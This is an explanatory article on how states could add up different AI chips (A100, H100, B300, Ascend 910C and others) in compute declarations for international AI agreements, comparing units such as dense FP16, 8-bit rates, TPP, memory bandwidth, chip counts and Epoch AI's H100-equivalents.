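# Units for adding up different AI chips in national compute declarations

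## What a compute declaration is and what a chip's datasheet tells

In a compute declaration, a state formally tells other states or an international body what AI chips it holds. An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built for the matrix arithmetic of AI. Companies train models on thousands of these chips at a time and then run the finished models on them. Researchers who study how states could verify AI agreements often focus on chips because chips are physical objects. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) argue that a state can place verifiable controls on chips more easily than on data or algorithms, the other two main inputs to AI.

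So far, compute declarations exist mostly as proposals. In November 2026 President Trump said that he and Xi Jinping had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that no details followed. Before the summit, the US Treasury Secretary had described more modest plans for the two countries to warn each other of safety problems and share methods of testing advanced systems, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). Telling each other how many chips they own would be a considerably bigger step.

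### What a declaration is for

A rule that no state may grow its compute stock by more than a tenth a year cannot be applied until each state has declared its present stock as a baseline. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe a low-tech way to do this, in which states report their chips, inspectors visit the data centers to count them, and security cameras then show whether any leave. The baseline also supports what they call compute accounting, in which a data center keeps a register of what its chips did and tries to show that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden training run.

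Rivals will also want to compare their stocks of chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that a state may refuse to limit itself if it cannot trust others to do the same, because one-sided restraint could leave it behind. A negotiator who hears that the other side's stock is "comparable" will want to know by what measure, because the choice of measure can decide which side appears to be ahead.

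And a declaration gives inspectors something to test. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) sketches a procedure in which inspectors pick unique identifiers at random from the declared list and the operator has to produce those chips. The sample need not be large. If one declared chip in twenty is missing, 60 random picks will hit at least one gap about 95% of the time, and this holds for a site with ten thousand chips as well as for one with a million. (An operator could always claim that a missing chip left yesterday, so the sketch has sites keep each chip for some minimum period.)

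This check cannot find chips that nobody declared. The same work found no state that had tried to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from a site under comprehensive international safeguards. Inspectors learned of secret sites in Syria, North Korea and Iran mainly through tips from intelligence agencies. Chips might well follow that pattern, with accurate records at declared sites and violations at undeclared ones. Hidden chips could also be harder to detect than secret enrichment, which scatters uranium particles that inspectors can detect at a distance, because a hidden data center has no obvious equivalent.

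### The inventory and the unit

"The declaration" can mean either an inventory or a unit of account. The inventory lists what exists and where. The chip accounts in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* would record the existence, location, technical specifications and unique identifier of every cutting-edge AI chip. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a registry that follows each chip from the factory to the data center to its destruction. The unit of account is the quantity used to add up the inventory or state a limit on it.

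A state might have 1,000 H100s and 3,000 A100s, two generations of data-center chip from the US company NVIDIA. Its inventory is complete once it lists these numbers and the chips' specifications, identifiers and addresses. But nobody can add up the state's computing power until someone decides how many A100s count as one H100.

The inventory depends on conventions about which chips qualify and what counts as one chip. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that manufacturers report production volumes, specifications and sales to an international registry, and its first step is to define which chips qualify. Such a definition usually sets a threshold for some performance figure. Operators can partition a single NVIDIA H100 into as many as seven instances, so a careless count of "GPUs" (graphics processors, the family to which the H100 belongs) could count one package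 as seven.

States may prefer to publish only a total, because it reveals less. Harack and colleagues call this the transparency-security tradeoff, in which the openness that proves compliance may also make a state less secure. But inspectors need an inventory to draw a random sample, and the parties need one to recompute old totals if they later change the unit. So the inventory probably has to exist, even if only inspectors see it.

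### Reading a datasheet

The values used to convert a list of chips into a total come mostly from datasheets, the tables of specifications that manufacturers publish. The H100 SXM is a useful example because many proposals measure other chips against the H100. "SXM" means that the chip comes as a module mounted directly on a server's board, while the H100 NVL is a card that fits a standard slot. The values in the table come from NVIDIA's product page, but the operations per second are halved for a reason explained below.

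| Datasheet figure | H100 SXM | H100 NVL |
|---|---|---|
| Peak dense FP16, trillion operations per second | 989.5 | 835.5 |
| Peak dense FP8, trillion operations per second | 1,979 | 1,670.5 |
| Memory capacity | 80 GB | 94 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 3.35 TB/s | 3.9 TB/s |
| Interconnect bandwidth (NVLink) | 900 GB/s | 600 GB/s |
| Maximum power | 700 W | 350–400 W |

These operations are multiplications and additions. Engineers abbreviate a floating-point operation as FLOP and floating-point operations per second as FLOP/s. The prefix tera stands for a trillion, peta for a thousand trillion and exa for a million trillion, so a thousand H100 SXMs have a rated speed of roughly one exaFLOP/s. People often confuse FLOP with FLOP/s. Rules about the size of a training run use FLOP, the total number of operations, while the capacity of a stock of chips is a rate, measured in FLOP/s.

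The rate depends on the number format, which is how many bits represent each number. FP16 uses sixteen bits and FP8 uses eight. In the post that introduced the H100, NVIDIA (2022) explained that FP8 halves the storage and doubles the throughput compared with FP16, but is less precise. The A100 has no FP8 mode, so by the same NVIDIA table, an H100 is equivalent to 3.2 A100s if both chips work in FP16, and to 6.4 if the H100 works in FP8 and the A100 in FP16.

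NVIDIA's rating for the H100 also assumes sparsity. Engineers can often set many of the numbers in a neural network to zero without much harm, and if the zeros fall in a suitable pattern, the H100 skips them. The rating counts the skipped operations as if the chip had performed them, which doubles the figure. A dense figure excludes this doubling. NVIDIA's product table marks the sparse figures with an asterisk (1,979 for FP16 and 3,958 for FP8). The University of Tübingen ML Cloud's *H100* page states that the values without sparsity are half of those.

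One H100 SXM has a rated speed of about 989, 1,979 or 3,958 trillion operations per second, depending on the number format and whether the rate is dense or sparse. The middle figure is ambiguous because it is both the sparse FP16 rate and the dense FP8 rate. In NVIDIA's table, 989 appears in the row for a different format, TF32, as a sparse rate that happens to equal the dense FP16 rate. Two states with identical chips could honestly declare totals that differ by a factor of four.

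Datasheets also change. In 2022 NVIDIA gave preliminary values of 1,000 trillion dense FP16 operations per second and 3 TB/s of memory bandwidth. The current table implies 989.5 trillion operations per second and lists a bandwidth of 3.35 TB/s. An agreed conversion table, which gives each chip model its value in the unit of account, would therefore have to include the edition of the datasheet used.

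Memory capacity limits the size of the model that fits on a chip. At two bytes per parameter (one of the adjustable numbers that make up a model), 80 GB holds at most 40 billion parameters, leaving no room for working data. Memory bandwidth is the speed at which the chip reads that memory. At 3.35 TB/s, the H100 SXM needs about 24 milliseconds to read all of it once. Interconnect bandwidth is the speed at which the chip exchanges data with other chips. NVIDIA's figure of 900 GB/s is the total for both directions over NVLink, its own fast connection between GPUs. The network between servers is bought separately, so a chip's datasheet does not show how well a whole data center is connected. Power is the electricity the chip draws. At 700 W each, a thousand H100 SXMs need 0.7 megawatts, not counting cooling and the rest of the server.

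Training and inference are limited by different items on this list. Training, which sets a model's parameters, runs large batches of examples through the model together, so each parameter the chip fetches from memory is used in many calculations and arithmetic speed tends to be the bottleneck. The chips must also keep exchanging their corrections to the parameters, called gradients, over the links between them. Inference runs the finished model. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and has to read its parameters again for each new token, so memory bandwidth is often the bottleneck. The text it sends to users is tiny compared with the data moved inside the system. Scher and Thiergart base a proposal on this difference. In it, 128 chips have fast links among themselves and a very slow link to the outside, so they could still serve text to users but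 could not efficiently join a larger training run. The slow outside link would not change the group's summed FLOP/s.

All these figures are rated values, and chips deliver less in real work. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) assume that chips reach 50% of their rated speed when they estimate the cost of training runs in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty that would forbid clusters above 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. Declaring delivered performance instead would be a problem because it varies enormously with the job. NVIDIA advertised gains for the H100 over the A100 of up to 9 times in training and up to 30 times in inference, while the H100's rated speed on dense FP16 is 3.2 times the A100's. The advertised gains were NVIDIA's own projections, and some of them compared clusters with different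 networks. A state that adopted the factor of 30 would shrink its declared A100 stock, in H100 terms, to about a tenth of what dense FP16 gives.

### Five tests for a unit

The purpose of declarations raises five questions about any unit. Can it be added up across different chips? Can an outsider check it? Does it track what the limit is meant to restrict? Will it still work for a new generation of chips? How easily can chipmakers design around it?

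Summing works well for rates of arithmetic if everyone uses the same number format and sparsity rule, but it works badly for interconnect bandwidth, because the total link speed of chips in two cities does not show whether those chips can work together. Even a sum of FLOP/s treats scattered chips as one pool. Harack and colleagues assume that training across many sites will lose little efficiency, which would justify the sum, but they chose this as a deliberately pessimistic assumption, not as a forecast.

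Outsiders can check packages and identifiers most easily. Datasheet values come next if the chip is on public sale. If a state designs a chip and uses it only at home, inspectors would need to run tests or trust the owner. Delivered performance is the hardest to check because it depends on the software and models that run on the chip, which owners guard closely. Checking power requires less access, because other states can learn something about power infrastructure from satellite images and intelligence.

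How well a unit works depends on what the declaration is meant to track. Suppose a data center cannot account for 200,000 chip-hours. At peak dense FP16, that is enough for about 7 × 10²³ operations on H100 SXMs but only about 2 × 10²³ on A100s, so chip-hours alone are a poor guide to how large a secret training run could be. For estimating how many copies of a finished model a state can run, memory bandwidth is probably a better guide than FLOP/s. Baker and colleagues warn that states can verify a technical rule perfectly and still miss the policy aim behind it. Hardware units also don't measure gains from better algorithms, which let developers get more capable models out of the same hardware.

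New chip generations bring features that an older unit may not cover. The H100 added FP8, so a treaty written for the A100 in FP16 terms would have left out half of the new chip's dense peak. A unit based on each chip's fastest format would have included the FP8 peak, but it would also have shown a 6.4-fold gain over the A100 on work that needs sixteen bits, about twice the real gain.

Chips can be designed around a unit because their specifications can vary independently. Compared with the H100 SXM, the H100 NVL has 84% of the arithmetic speed, 67% of the interconnect bandwidth and at most 57% of the power, but 116% of the memory bandwidth. NVIDIA presumably chose that mix for commercial reasons, but a designer facing a treaty limit could make the same kind of trades to hold down whichever figure the limit counts while raising the others. With some units, a state could lower its total without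 a new design. The H100 SXM's maximum power is configurable, so a state that declared its compute in watts could reduce its total by lowering that setting, without giving up any chips.

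## Counting chips: two national stocks compared in six units

How much the choice of unit matters depends on which chips a state owns. The table below gives the ratings of five chips that a national stock might contain: the A100, the H100, the H20 (a version of the H100 that NVIDIA slowed down to comply with US export rules on China), the B300 (from NVIDIA's later Blackwell generation) and the Ascend 910C (from the Chinese company Huawei). All rates are dense, in trillions of operations per second. Total processing performance (TPP), the US export-control measure, is a chip's rate multiplied by the bit length of the numbers, using whichever format gives the highest product.

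| Chip | FP16 | 8-bit | FP4 | TPP | Memory | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 624 (INT8) | none | 4,992 | 80 GB | 2.0 TB/s |
| H100 SXM | 989.5 | 1,979 (FP8) | none | 15,832 | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s |
| H20 | 148 | 296 (FP8) | none | 2,368 | 96 GB | 4.0 TB/s |
| B300 | 2,250 | 4,500 (FP8) | 13,500 | 54,000 | 268 GB | 8.0 TB/s |
| Ascend 910C | about 750 | about 1,500 (INT8) | none | about 12,000 | 128 GB | 3.2 TB/s |

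Some of these values are more certain than others. The B300's rates are NVIDIA's figures for an eight-chip board, divided by eight and then halved where the listed rate is sparse. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA B300* lists the same FP4 rate and 268 GB of usable memory, although NVIDIA advertises 288 GB. One copy of NVIDIA's datasheet for the eight-chip B300 server (NVIDIA, 2025) lists a total memory bandwidth of 64 TB/s, while another lists 62 TB/s.

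The H20's FP8 rate comes from *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), by the US think tank IFP. For the 910C, IFP gives only a comparison with the H200, which matches the H100's processing power but has faster memory. According to IFP, the H200 has about 32% more processing power and 50% more memory bandwidth than the 910C, which implies that the 910C performs roughly 1,500 trillion 8-bit operations per second and has 3.2 TB/s of bandwidth. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* gives the same bandwidth. The 910C's memory capacity and both of the H20's memory figures are widely reported values, which the makers would need to confirm for use in a treaty's conversion table.

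Even the name "B300" is not quite specific enough. In a post about the chip's design, NVIDIA rates it at 15,000 trillion operations per second in FP4 and 5,000 trillion in FP8, both about 11% higher than the figures in the table. IFP gives these higher figures for the GB300, the version NVIDIA sells in racks of 72.

### The totals

The two countries in this comparison are invented. Country A has 100,000 each of the B300, H100 and A100. Country B has 300,000 Ascend 910Cs, 400,000 H20s and 200,000 A100s.

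| Unit | Country A | Country B | A : B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 300,000 | 900,000 | 1 : 3 |
| Dense FP16 | 355 exaFLOP/s | 347 exaFLOP/s | 1.02 : 1 |
| Dense 8-bit | 710 exaFLOP/s | 693 exaFLOP/s | 1.02 : 1 |
| Aggregate TPP | 7.48 billion | 5.55 billion | 1.35 : 1 |
| Memory capacity | 42.8 petabytes | 92.8 petabytes | 1 : 2.2 |
| Memory bandwidth | 1,335 petabytes/s | 2,960 petabytes/s | 1 : 2.2 |

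Depending on the unit, Country A has a third as much as Country B or a third more.

A has fewer chips than B, but the two stocks are nearly equal in FP16 because one B300 is rated the same as three 910Cs. A's B300s and B's 910Cs each total 225 exaFLOP/s, and the remaining chips add 130 exaFLOP/s for A and 122 for B. The ratio is the same in 8-bit because all five chips are rated twice as fast in 8-bit as in FP16.

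That second result is partly luck. The 8-bit row uses FP8 for the chips that have it, and INT8, a format for whole numbers, for the A100 and 910C. ChinaTalk notes that most studies compare chips in INT8. The choice makes no difference for the H100, which runs both formats at the same speed. But NVIDIA rates the eight-chip B300 board at 3 quadrillion INT8 operations per second with sparsity, down from 72 quadrillion for the equivalent board with B200s (the B300's predecessor). Each B300 therefore performs fewer than 200 trillion dense INT8 operations per second, less than a third of an A100's rate. If every chip were counted in INT8, A would fall behind B by a ratio of 1:2.5.

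The FP16 and 8-bit comparisons also diverge with Rubin, the generation after Blackwell. NVIDIA's preliminary specifications list 4 petaFLOP/s per Rubin chip in dense FP16 and 17.5 in dense FP8, more than four times as much. If A replaced its B300s with Rubins, it would lead B by 1.5:1 in FP16 and by 2.9:1 in 8-bit.

A's lead in TPP comes entirely from the B300 being three times as fast in FP4 as in FP8. Halving the bit length usually doubles the rate, which leaves the product of the two unchanged, but the B300's threefold increase raises its TPP from 36,000 to 54,000. The B200 is only twice as fast in FP4, so if A had bought B200s instead, the TPP ratio would also be 1.02:1. How much this lead matters depends on whether four-bit arithmetic is good enough for the work. In late 2025, industry experts told IFP that AI companies were not yet using FP4 to speed up training on Blackwell chips.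 A unit that used each chip's rate in its fastest format, without multiplying by bit length, would favor A even more, putting it ahead by 2.3:1.

B's lead in memory bandwidth depends on the H20, because NVIDIA cut that chip's arithmetic speed but left its memory fast. The H20s provide 17% of B's FP16 total but 54% of its memory bandwidth. Without them, the two countries would have almost the same bandwidth.

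Is B's extra bandwidth useful or just a quirk of the unit? Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, use a standard formula called the roofline model, which can answer this. If a chip has a peak rate P and a memory bandwidth M, and a job performs I operations for every byte it reads from memory, then the chip's speed on that job is at most

min(P, M × I).

On an 8-bit job with 100 operations per byte, a B300 can reach at most 800 trillion of its 4,500 trillion operations per second, because its memory can't supply data fast enough. An H20 can reach its full 296 trillion. Summed over the stocks, A's ceiling is about 134 exaFLOP/s and B's about 254, so B could do up to 1.9 times as much of this work. From about 600 operations per byte upwards, memory no longer limits any of the five chips and the countries are level again. Patel and Singh place writing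 text far towards the memory-limited end of this range and processing a long prompt at the other end. B is therefore ahead for some work, which the FP16 total does not show.

### What a plain chip count rewards

The chip count is the easiest of the six units to inspect. It requires no agreement on number formats or how to treat sparsity, and it works even for a chip whose maker publishes no specifications.

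A chip count gives an A100 the same weight as a B300, which has seven times its FP16 rate. If a treaty capped each country at 300,000 chips, Country A would already comply. Country B would have to give up 600,000 and would presumably keep its 910Cs, so it would lose two-thirds of its chips but only 35% of its FP16 total.

A freeze at current numbers would be even easier to get around. If B could buy B300s, it could replace its 400,000 H20s with them and increase its FP16 total from 347 to 1,187 exaFLOP/s while still declaring 900,000 chips. Any limit on the number of chips encourages states to buy the largest ones available and designers to put more into each package.

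### What counts as one chip

Designers already combine dies in one package for commercial reasons. A die is a single piece of silicon cut from a wafer, and the machines that print the circuits limit its size. The B300 gets past this limit by combining two dies of about the maximum size. NVIDIA connects them with a 10 TB/s link, and software treats the pair as one GPU. The 910C also has two dies. Counted in dies, A has 400,000 and B has 1.2 million. The ratio happens to stay at 1:3 because both countries own some two-die chips, but switching from packages to dies would double the total for a state with only B300s and not change it for a state with only H100s.

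NVIDIA itself has switched between counting packages and counting dies. In 2025 it announced that from Rubin onwards it would count each die as a GPU (CRN, *10 Big Nvidia GTC 2025 Announcements*, 2025). The existing rack with 72 Blackwell packages was called the NVL72, but the similar Rubin rack, also with 72 packages, was to be called the NVL144. Patel, Xie and Nishball (2025), in *NVIDIA GTC 2025*, joked that rival chipmaker AMD was missing an opportunity, because its MI300X has eight compute dies per package and AMD could have claimed 64 GPUs for a server with eight packages. NVIDIA later went back to counting packages. Its January launch announcement used the name Vera Rubin NVL72 (NVIDIA, 2026), and CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* explains that the 72 refers to packages.

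The confusion also affected sales figures that a negotiator might quote. In March 2025 NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that the four largest US cloud companies had bought 1.3 million GPUs of the Hopper generation (which includes the H100) in 2024, and compared this with their orders for Blackwell. Futuriom's *NVIDIA's CEO Talks Up AI Factories* (2025) reported 1.8 million Blackwell packages containing 3.6 million dies, whereas Forrester's *NVIDIA GTC 2025* reported nearly 3.6 million Blackwell GPUs. Purchases grew by 38% if Blackwell is counted in packages, but nearly tripled if it is counted in dies.

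Larger modules cause the same problem in the other direction. NVIDIA calls a module with one ordinary processor and two GPU packages a "superchip". The January 2026 announcement refers to hundreds of thousands of Vera Rubin superchips, and a state that counted each as one chip would leave out half of the GPU packages.

Changes in chip design can distort counts of either packages or dies. Patel and colleagues describe plans for Rubin Ultra, a 2027 product with four compute dies in each package and twice Rubin's rated speed. Under a limit on packages, a state could double its capacity by switching from Rubin to Rubin Ultra. A limit on dies would prevent this, but it would not work for Cerebras, a US company that makes a single processor out of a whole wafer. Its WSE-3 has more than 50 times the silicon area of an H100 but would still count as one die. Measuring silicon area would fix this but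 would count the A100 and H100 as almost equal, although the H100 is more than three times as fast in FP16.

Packages as sold are probably the best unit for an inventory. Inspectors can see them, and the model number determines how many dies are inside, so the conversion table can give a larger package a larger value.

### Two countries with equal totals

Adding up performance instead of packages weights each chip sensibly, but the total no longer shows what is in the stock. ChinaTalk's 2026 article illustrates this with two imaginary countries that each have 2 million H100-equivalents (a chip's rated performance divided by that of one H100).

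Nvidiana reaches that total with about 1.55 million chips. It has 300,000 Blackwells and Rubins, closely connected in a handful of data centers, plus 600,000 H100s and H800s (a version for the Chinese market) and around 650,000 lesser chips. Huaweiopolis needs about 7 million chips. It has perhaps 50,000 frontier chips spread over several clusters and 450,000 mid-tier chips. The other 6.5 million or so are older chips, inference chips like the H20 and repurposed general hardware. ChinaTalk argues that Nvidiana can train the next generation of frontier models and that Huaweiopolis cannot, no matter how many more chips it adds.

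The best support for this comes from the links between chips. With weaker chips, the same training run needs more of them, so more gradient data must travel over connections slower than a chip's own memory. Even within one server of eight B200s, ChinaTalk puts memory bandwidth at 64 TB/s and bandwidth between the chips at 14.4 TB/s. Connections between servers are slower still, and a country with 4.5 times as many chips relies on them more. H100-equivalents don't measure the speed of these connections or how much a country relies on them.

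ChinaTalk makes a much weaker argument when it claims that much of Huaweiopolis's arithmetic would be useless for inference because its chips have slow memory. That claim rests on bandwidth per chip, but when two countries have equal arithmetic totals, the relevant measure is bandwidth per operation, and the weaker chips do better on it. For every thousand 8-bit operations, a 910C can read about 2.1 bytes and an H20 about 13.5, compared with 1.8 for a B300 and 1.7 for an H100. This is why Country B had more than twice Country A's bandwidth at nearly equal arithmetic.

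The claim that more chips would never close the gap also goes further than the evidence. ChinaTalk doesn't estimate how much training speed Huaweiopolis would lose. IFP argues that performance per chip has limited strategic relevance where buyers can network different chips in similar ways, because they can make up the difference by adding chips. It estimates that a cluster of H200s could match a cluster of B300s in training for around 50% more money. Huaweiopolis has a far worse mix than a stock of H200s, and IFP warns that Huawei's chips do worse in practice than on paper, so the penalty would presumably be much larger. But someone could still estimate it, given an inventory that lists how many chips of each type share a fast network at each site.

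### How a B200 came to count double

ChinaTalk's article also shows how a total can double by accident. It gives the B200 "roughly 10 petaFLOPs of dense FP8 performance". NVIDIA's *DGX B200 datasheet* (2026) lists 72 petaFLOP/s with sparsity and 36 without for eight chips, which is 4.5 dense petaFLOP/s per chip. ChinaTalk probably took its figure from NVIDIA's comparison of its chip generations, which lists 10 petaFLOP/s as both Blackwell's sparse FP8 rate and its dense FP4 rate.

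A B200 is worth 2.3 H100-equivalents in dense FP8 and 5.1 if its rating is 10. Suppose that Nvidiana's 300,000 frontier chips were all B200s and its 650,000 lesser chips were all A100s. Its stock would come to about 1.5 million H100-equivalents with the dense rating and 2.3 million with the inflated one. (Nvidiana could still reach 2 million honestly if about a quarter of its frontier chips were Rubins.)

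The error also affected another comparison. ChinaTalk divided the 10 petaFLOP/s by four to estimate the B200's speed with 32-bit numbers, and concluded that one B200 matches roughly 20,000 of the microcontrollers found in cars. NVIDIA rates the B200 at 75 trillion operations per second in ordinary FP32, which makes the ratio about 625. With TF32, a shortened format that NVIDIA's chips use for matrix arithmetic, it would be about 9,400. ChinaTalk is still right that a microcontroller does not belong in a count of AI chips, but the size of the gap depends heavily on the number format.

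Other specialists have made similar slips. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shares Blackwell Ultra's secrets* lists a dense FP8 rate for the B200 (4.5 petaFLOP/s) and a sparse one for the B300 (10 petaFLOP/s), so the newer chip looks about twice as fast, although NVIDIA rates the two equally in FP8. IFP lists a server of eight A100s at 5 petaFLOP/s in FP16, or 625 trillion operations per second per chip. This is the A100's sparse rate, but IFP gives dense rates for the newer servers on the same list. Patel and colleagues complain that NVIDIA advertises sparse rates that "no one uses", but they also described Rubin's 50 petaFLOP/s in FP4 as dense. NVIDIA now labels that figure as sparse and gives a dense FP4 rate of 35 petaFLOP/s for training, though it may have revised the specification since they wrote.

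A state could make the same mistake on purpose. All of Country A's chips have sparse ratings, so it could double its FP16 total from 355 to 710 exaFLOP/s by copying the sparse figures from NVIDIA's product tables. This would raise its future limits if the treaty set them as a percentage of the declared baseline. Because 710 is also A's correct total in dense 8-bit arithmetic, no one could detect the inflation from the number alone.

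## H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's chip database

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* is a public database of how many AI chips the main makers have sold, with totals in H100-equivalents (H100e). Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, built it mainly to help people understand how computing power affects AI progress and AI's impact on society. A state with different types of AI chips could use the same method to declare its total.

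To value a chip, Epoch AI divides its peak dense 8-bit rate, in FP8 or INT8, by the H100's. If a stock has nᵢ chips of type i, each rated at Rᵢ trillion 8-bit operations per second, then

H100e = Σ nᵢ × Rᵢ / 1,979.

Google's TPUv7 has about 2.3 times the H100's 8-bit rate, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents (H100e). If a chip has no 8-bit mode, Epoch AI uses its 16-bit rate. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues defines H100e differently, so a declaration would have to say which definition it uses.

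### Estimating the world's stock

In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* reported that cumulative sales had passed 15 million H100e and that these chips would draw over 10 gigawatts. The count covered NVIDIA, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. Epoch AI has since added Cambricon, a Chinese chipmaker. A later edition of its methodology gives a total of about 20 million H100e, more than half of it sold in 2025. The total leaves out chips from Intel, from startups such as Cerebras and Groq, and those Meta and Microsoft design for themselves. Epoch AI believes the excluded chips make up less than 10% of the world's AI computing power.

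Epoch AI's *AI chip production* breaks the sales down by quarter. The rows from late January 2026 add up to about 20.7 million chips and 18.1 million H100e, so the average chip was slightly weaker than an H100.

Few chipmakers disclose how many chips they sell, so Epoch AI estimates NVIDIA's sales by splitting the company's AI hardware revenue among chip models and dividing each share by an estimated price. In late 2025, NVIDIA's chief executive said the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips and 3 million Blackwell packages outside China by October. Epoch AI's corresponding estimates were 4.3 million and 2.54 million, about 8% too high for Hopper and 15% too low for Blackwell.

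That is better than the database's stated uncertainty. Most of its 90% intervals span about a factor of two, and Epoch AI is least confident about Amazon. A state that declares its own chips can count them, so most of this uncertainty would disappear. Other states could compare the declaration with the database, but the check would be weak. With an interval of about 1.5 times in either direction, a state could hide almost a third of its stock and still declare a plausible total.

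Customs records provide the closest thing to national totals. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips that China makes itself. These shares are based on where the chips are located, while Epoch AI's separate ownership data are based on which companies control them. Epoch AI notes that US cloud companies often build data centers abroad. Two states could therefore both declare the same chips, one as host and the other as the owner's home country, unless the parties agree on a rule.

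### Does the choice of eight bits matter?

Epoch AI uses the H100 as the reference chip because it was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024, and because a number of familiar chips is easier to grasp than a number of operations. The second reason seems right, since 20 million H100e is about 4 × 10²² operations per second, which hardly anyone can picture. But the name makes it easy to mistake the total for a number of physical chips. According to the January table, NVIDIA had sold about 1.5 million H20s, almost as many as its B200s, but those H20s count as only 224,000 H100e.

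Epoch AI chose eight bits because it understands that AI companies now widely use 8-bit formats for inference and that the major labs also train in them. It says the choice usually makes no difference, because a chip's peak rate tends to double when the numbers are half as long. As a test of this claim, the table shows the values of five chips in H100e under four rules, each of which divides a chip's figure by the H100's corresponding figure. The B200's FP4 rate comes from SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference*, and the Rubin figures are NVIDIA's preliminary ones.

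| Chip | FP16 | 8-bit | TPP | Fastest format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| H20 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| B200 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 4.5 |
| B300 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 3.4 | 6.8 |
| Rubin | 4.0 | 8.8 | 8.8 | 17.7 |

(The database itself gives the B200 and B300 a value of 2.5, because it uses the ratings of the versions sold in racks of 72, which are about a tenth higher.)

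The claim holds for the A100 and H20, and also for the B200 as long as the unit doesn't treat a 4-bit operation as equal to an 8-bit one. It fails for the B300, whose throughput triples from FP8 to FP4, and for Rubin, whose throughput rises even more from FP16 to FP8. So it was a good approximation for the chips of 2023 and 2024 but is getting worse with each generation.

The B300 counts the same as the B200 in H100e because their 8-bit rates are the same. A state could replace every B200 with a B300 and declare the same total. But NVIDIA claims, according to DataCenterNews, that the B300 performs 1.5 times as many FP4 operations and cuts the cost per token by up to a third when a model reads very long prompts. The database estimates that buyers pay about $43,000 for a B300 and $37,000 for a B200. Epoch AI thinks most of the extra cost comes from added memory, which H100e doesn't count either.

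Switching the Blackwell chips in the January table to TPP would raise the world total from 18 million to about 19 million H100e, and rating them in their fastest format would raise it to about 27 million. The effect on a comparison between rivals can be larger because their chips differ. IFP estimated that, without exports or smuggling to China, the United States would have 21 to 49 times as much AI compute from 2026 production as China, depending on whether one rates Blackwell chips in FP8 or FP4.

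Which rating is better depends on whether the chips are used for training or inference. The 8-bit rating is probably the better guide to training capacity for now, because AI companies weren't yet using FP4 to speed up training in late 2025, according to the experts IFP consulted. FP4 already matters for inference, and SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA H100 SXM* notes that Blackwell chips outperform the H100 when companies serve models in FP4.

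Using each chip's fastest format for everything would be a mistake, though. In *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) criticize a popular measure of GPU progress that does this, mixing rates from FP16 down to FP4. The measure shows nearly twice the progress they find with a fixed format. They also doubt that chipmakers can keep moving to shorter number formats.

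### Chips that don't fit the rule

Allowing either FP8 or INT8 avoids absurd results. If the database accepted only FP8, the A100 would have no 8-bit rate, and using only INT8 would make the B300 count as less than a tenth of an H100.

Because of this flexibility, the database values an A100 at about twice what it is worth to a lab that trains in FP8. INT8 uses whole numbers, so an A100 can't run a training job written for FP8 at its INT8 speed. It has to run the job in 16 bits, where its 312 trillion operations per second are 16% of the H100's FP8 rate.

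Chips that gain no speed from shorter numbers have the opposite problem. A state that owned only such chips would declare half as much computing power in 8-bit H100e as in 16-bit H100e. Google's TPU v4 appears to be one of these chips. Its value in the January table is 0.14 H100e, which corresponds to 275 trillion operations per second, also its widely reported 16-bit rate. Measured against the H100 in FP16, it would be worth 0.28 H100e.

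Sometimes nobody outside the company knows a chip's rate. For Cambricon's Siyuan 590, Epoch AI uses a press report of 512 trillion INT8 operations per second, which makes the chip worth 0.26 H100e. A slide that reportedly comes from a talk by the company's co-founder lists 345 trillion in FP16, which would give 0.35. An analyst's figure for the chip's TPP gives 0.28. Such a gap is tolerable in the database because Cambricon sold only about 135,000 of these chips in 2024 and 2025. Under a treaty, Cambricon's home government would prefer the lowest of the three values if the treaty capped its stock, and the highest if the treaty allowed growth from a declared baseline.

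### Old chips and new ones

A chip's value in H100e doesn't change as it ages, so an A100 that still works in 2030 will still count as 0.32. Its share of the total shrinks, though, at a rate that depends on what the unit measures.

Del Sozzo and colleagues studied NVIDIA's data-center GPUs from the mid-2000s to 2025. Dense FP16 speed doubled every 1.43 years, while memory size and bandwidth doubled only every 3.3 to 3.4 years. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware*, an older analysis, also found that arithmetic speed grew faster than memory bandwidth, with doubling times of 2.3 and 4.1 years.

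On the faster trend, a five-year-old chip would have about 9% of a new chip's arithmetic speed and 35% of its memory bandwidth. The A100, which is about five years older than the B300, has 14% of its arithmetic speed and 25% of its memory bandwidth, so the gap is narrower than the trend predicts but still considerable. In Country A, which has 100,000 each of the A100, H100 and B300, the A100s make up 9% of the total in H100e and 15% in memory bandwidth. A state with older chips would therefore look weaker in H100e than in a bandwidth unit.

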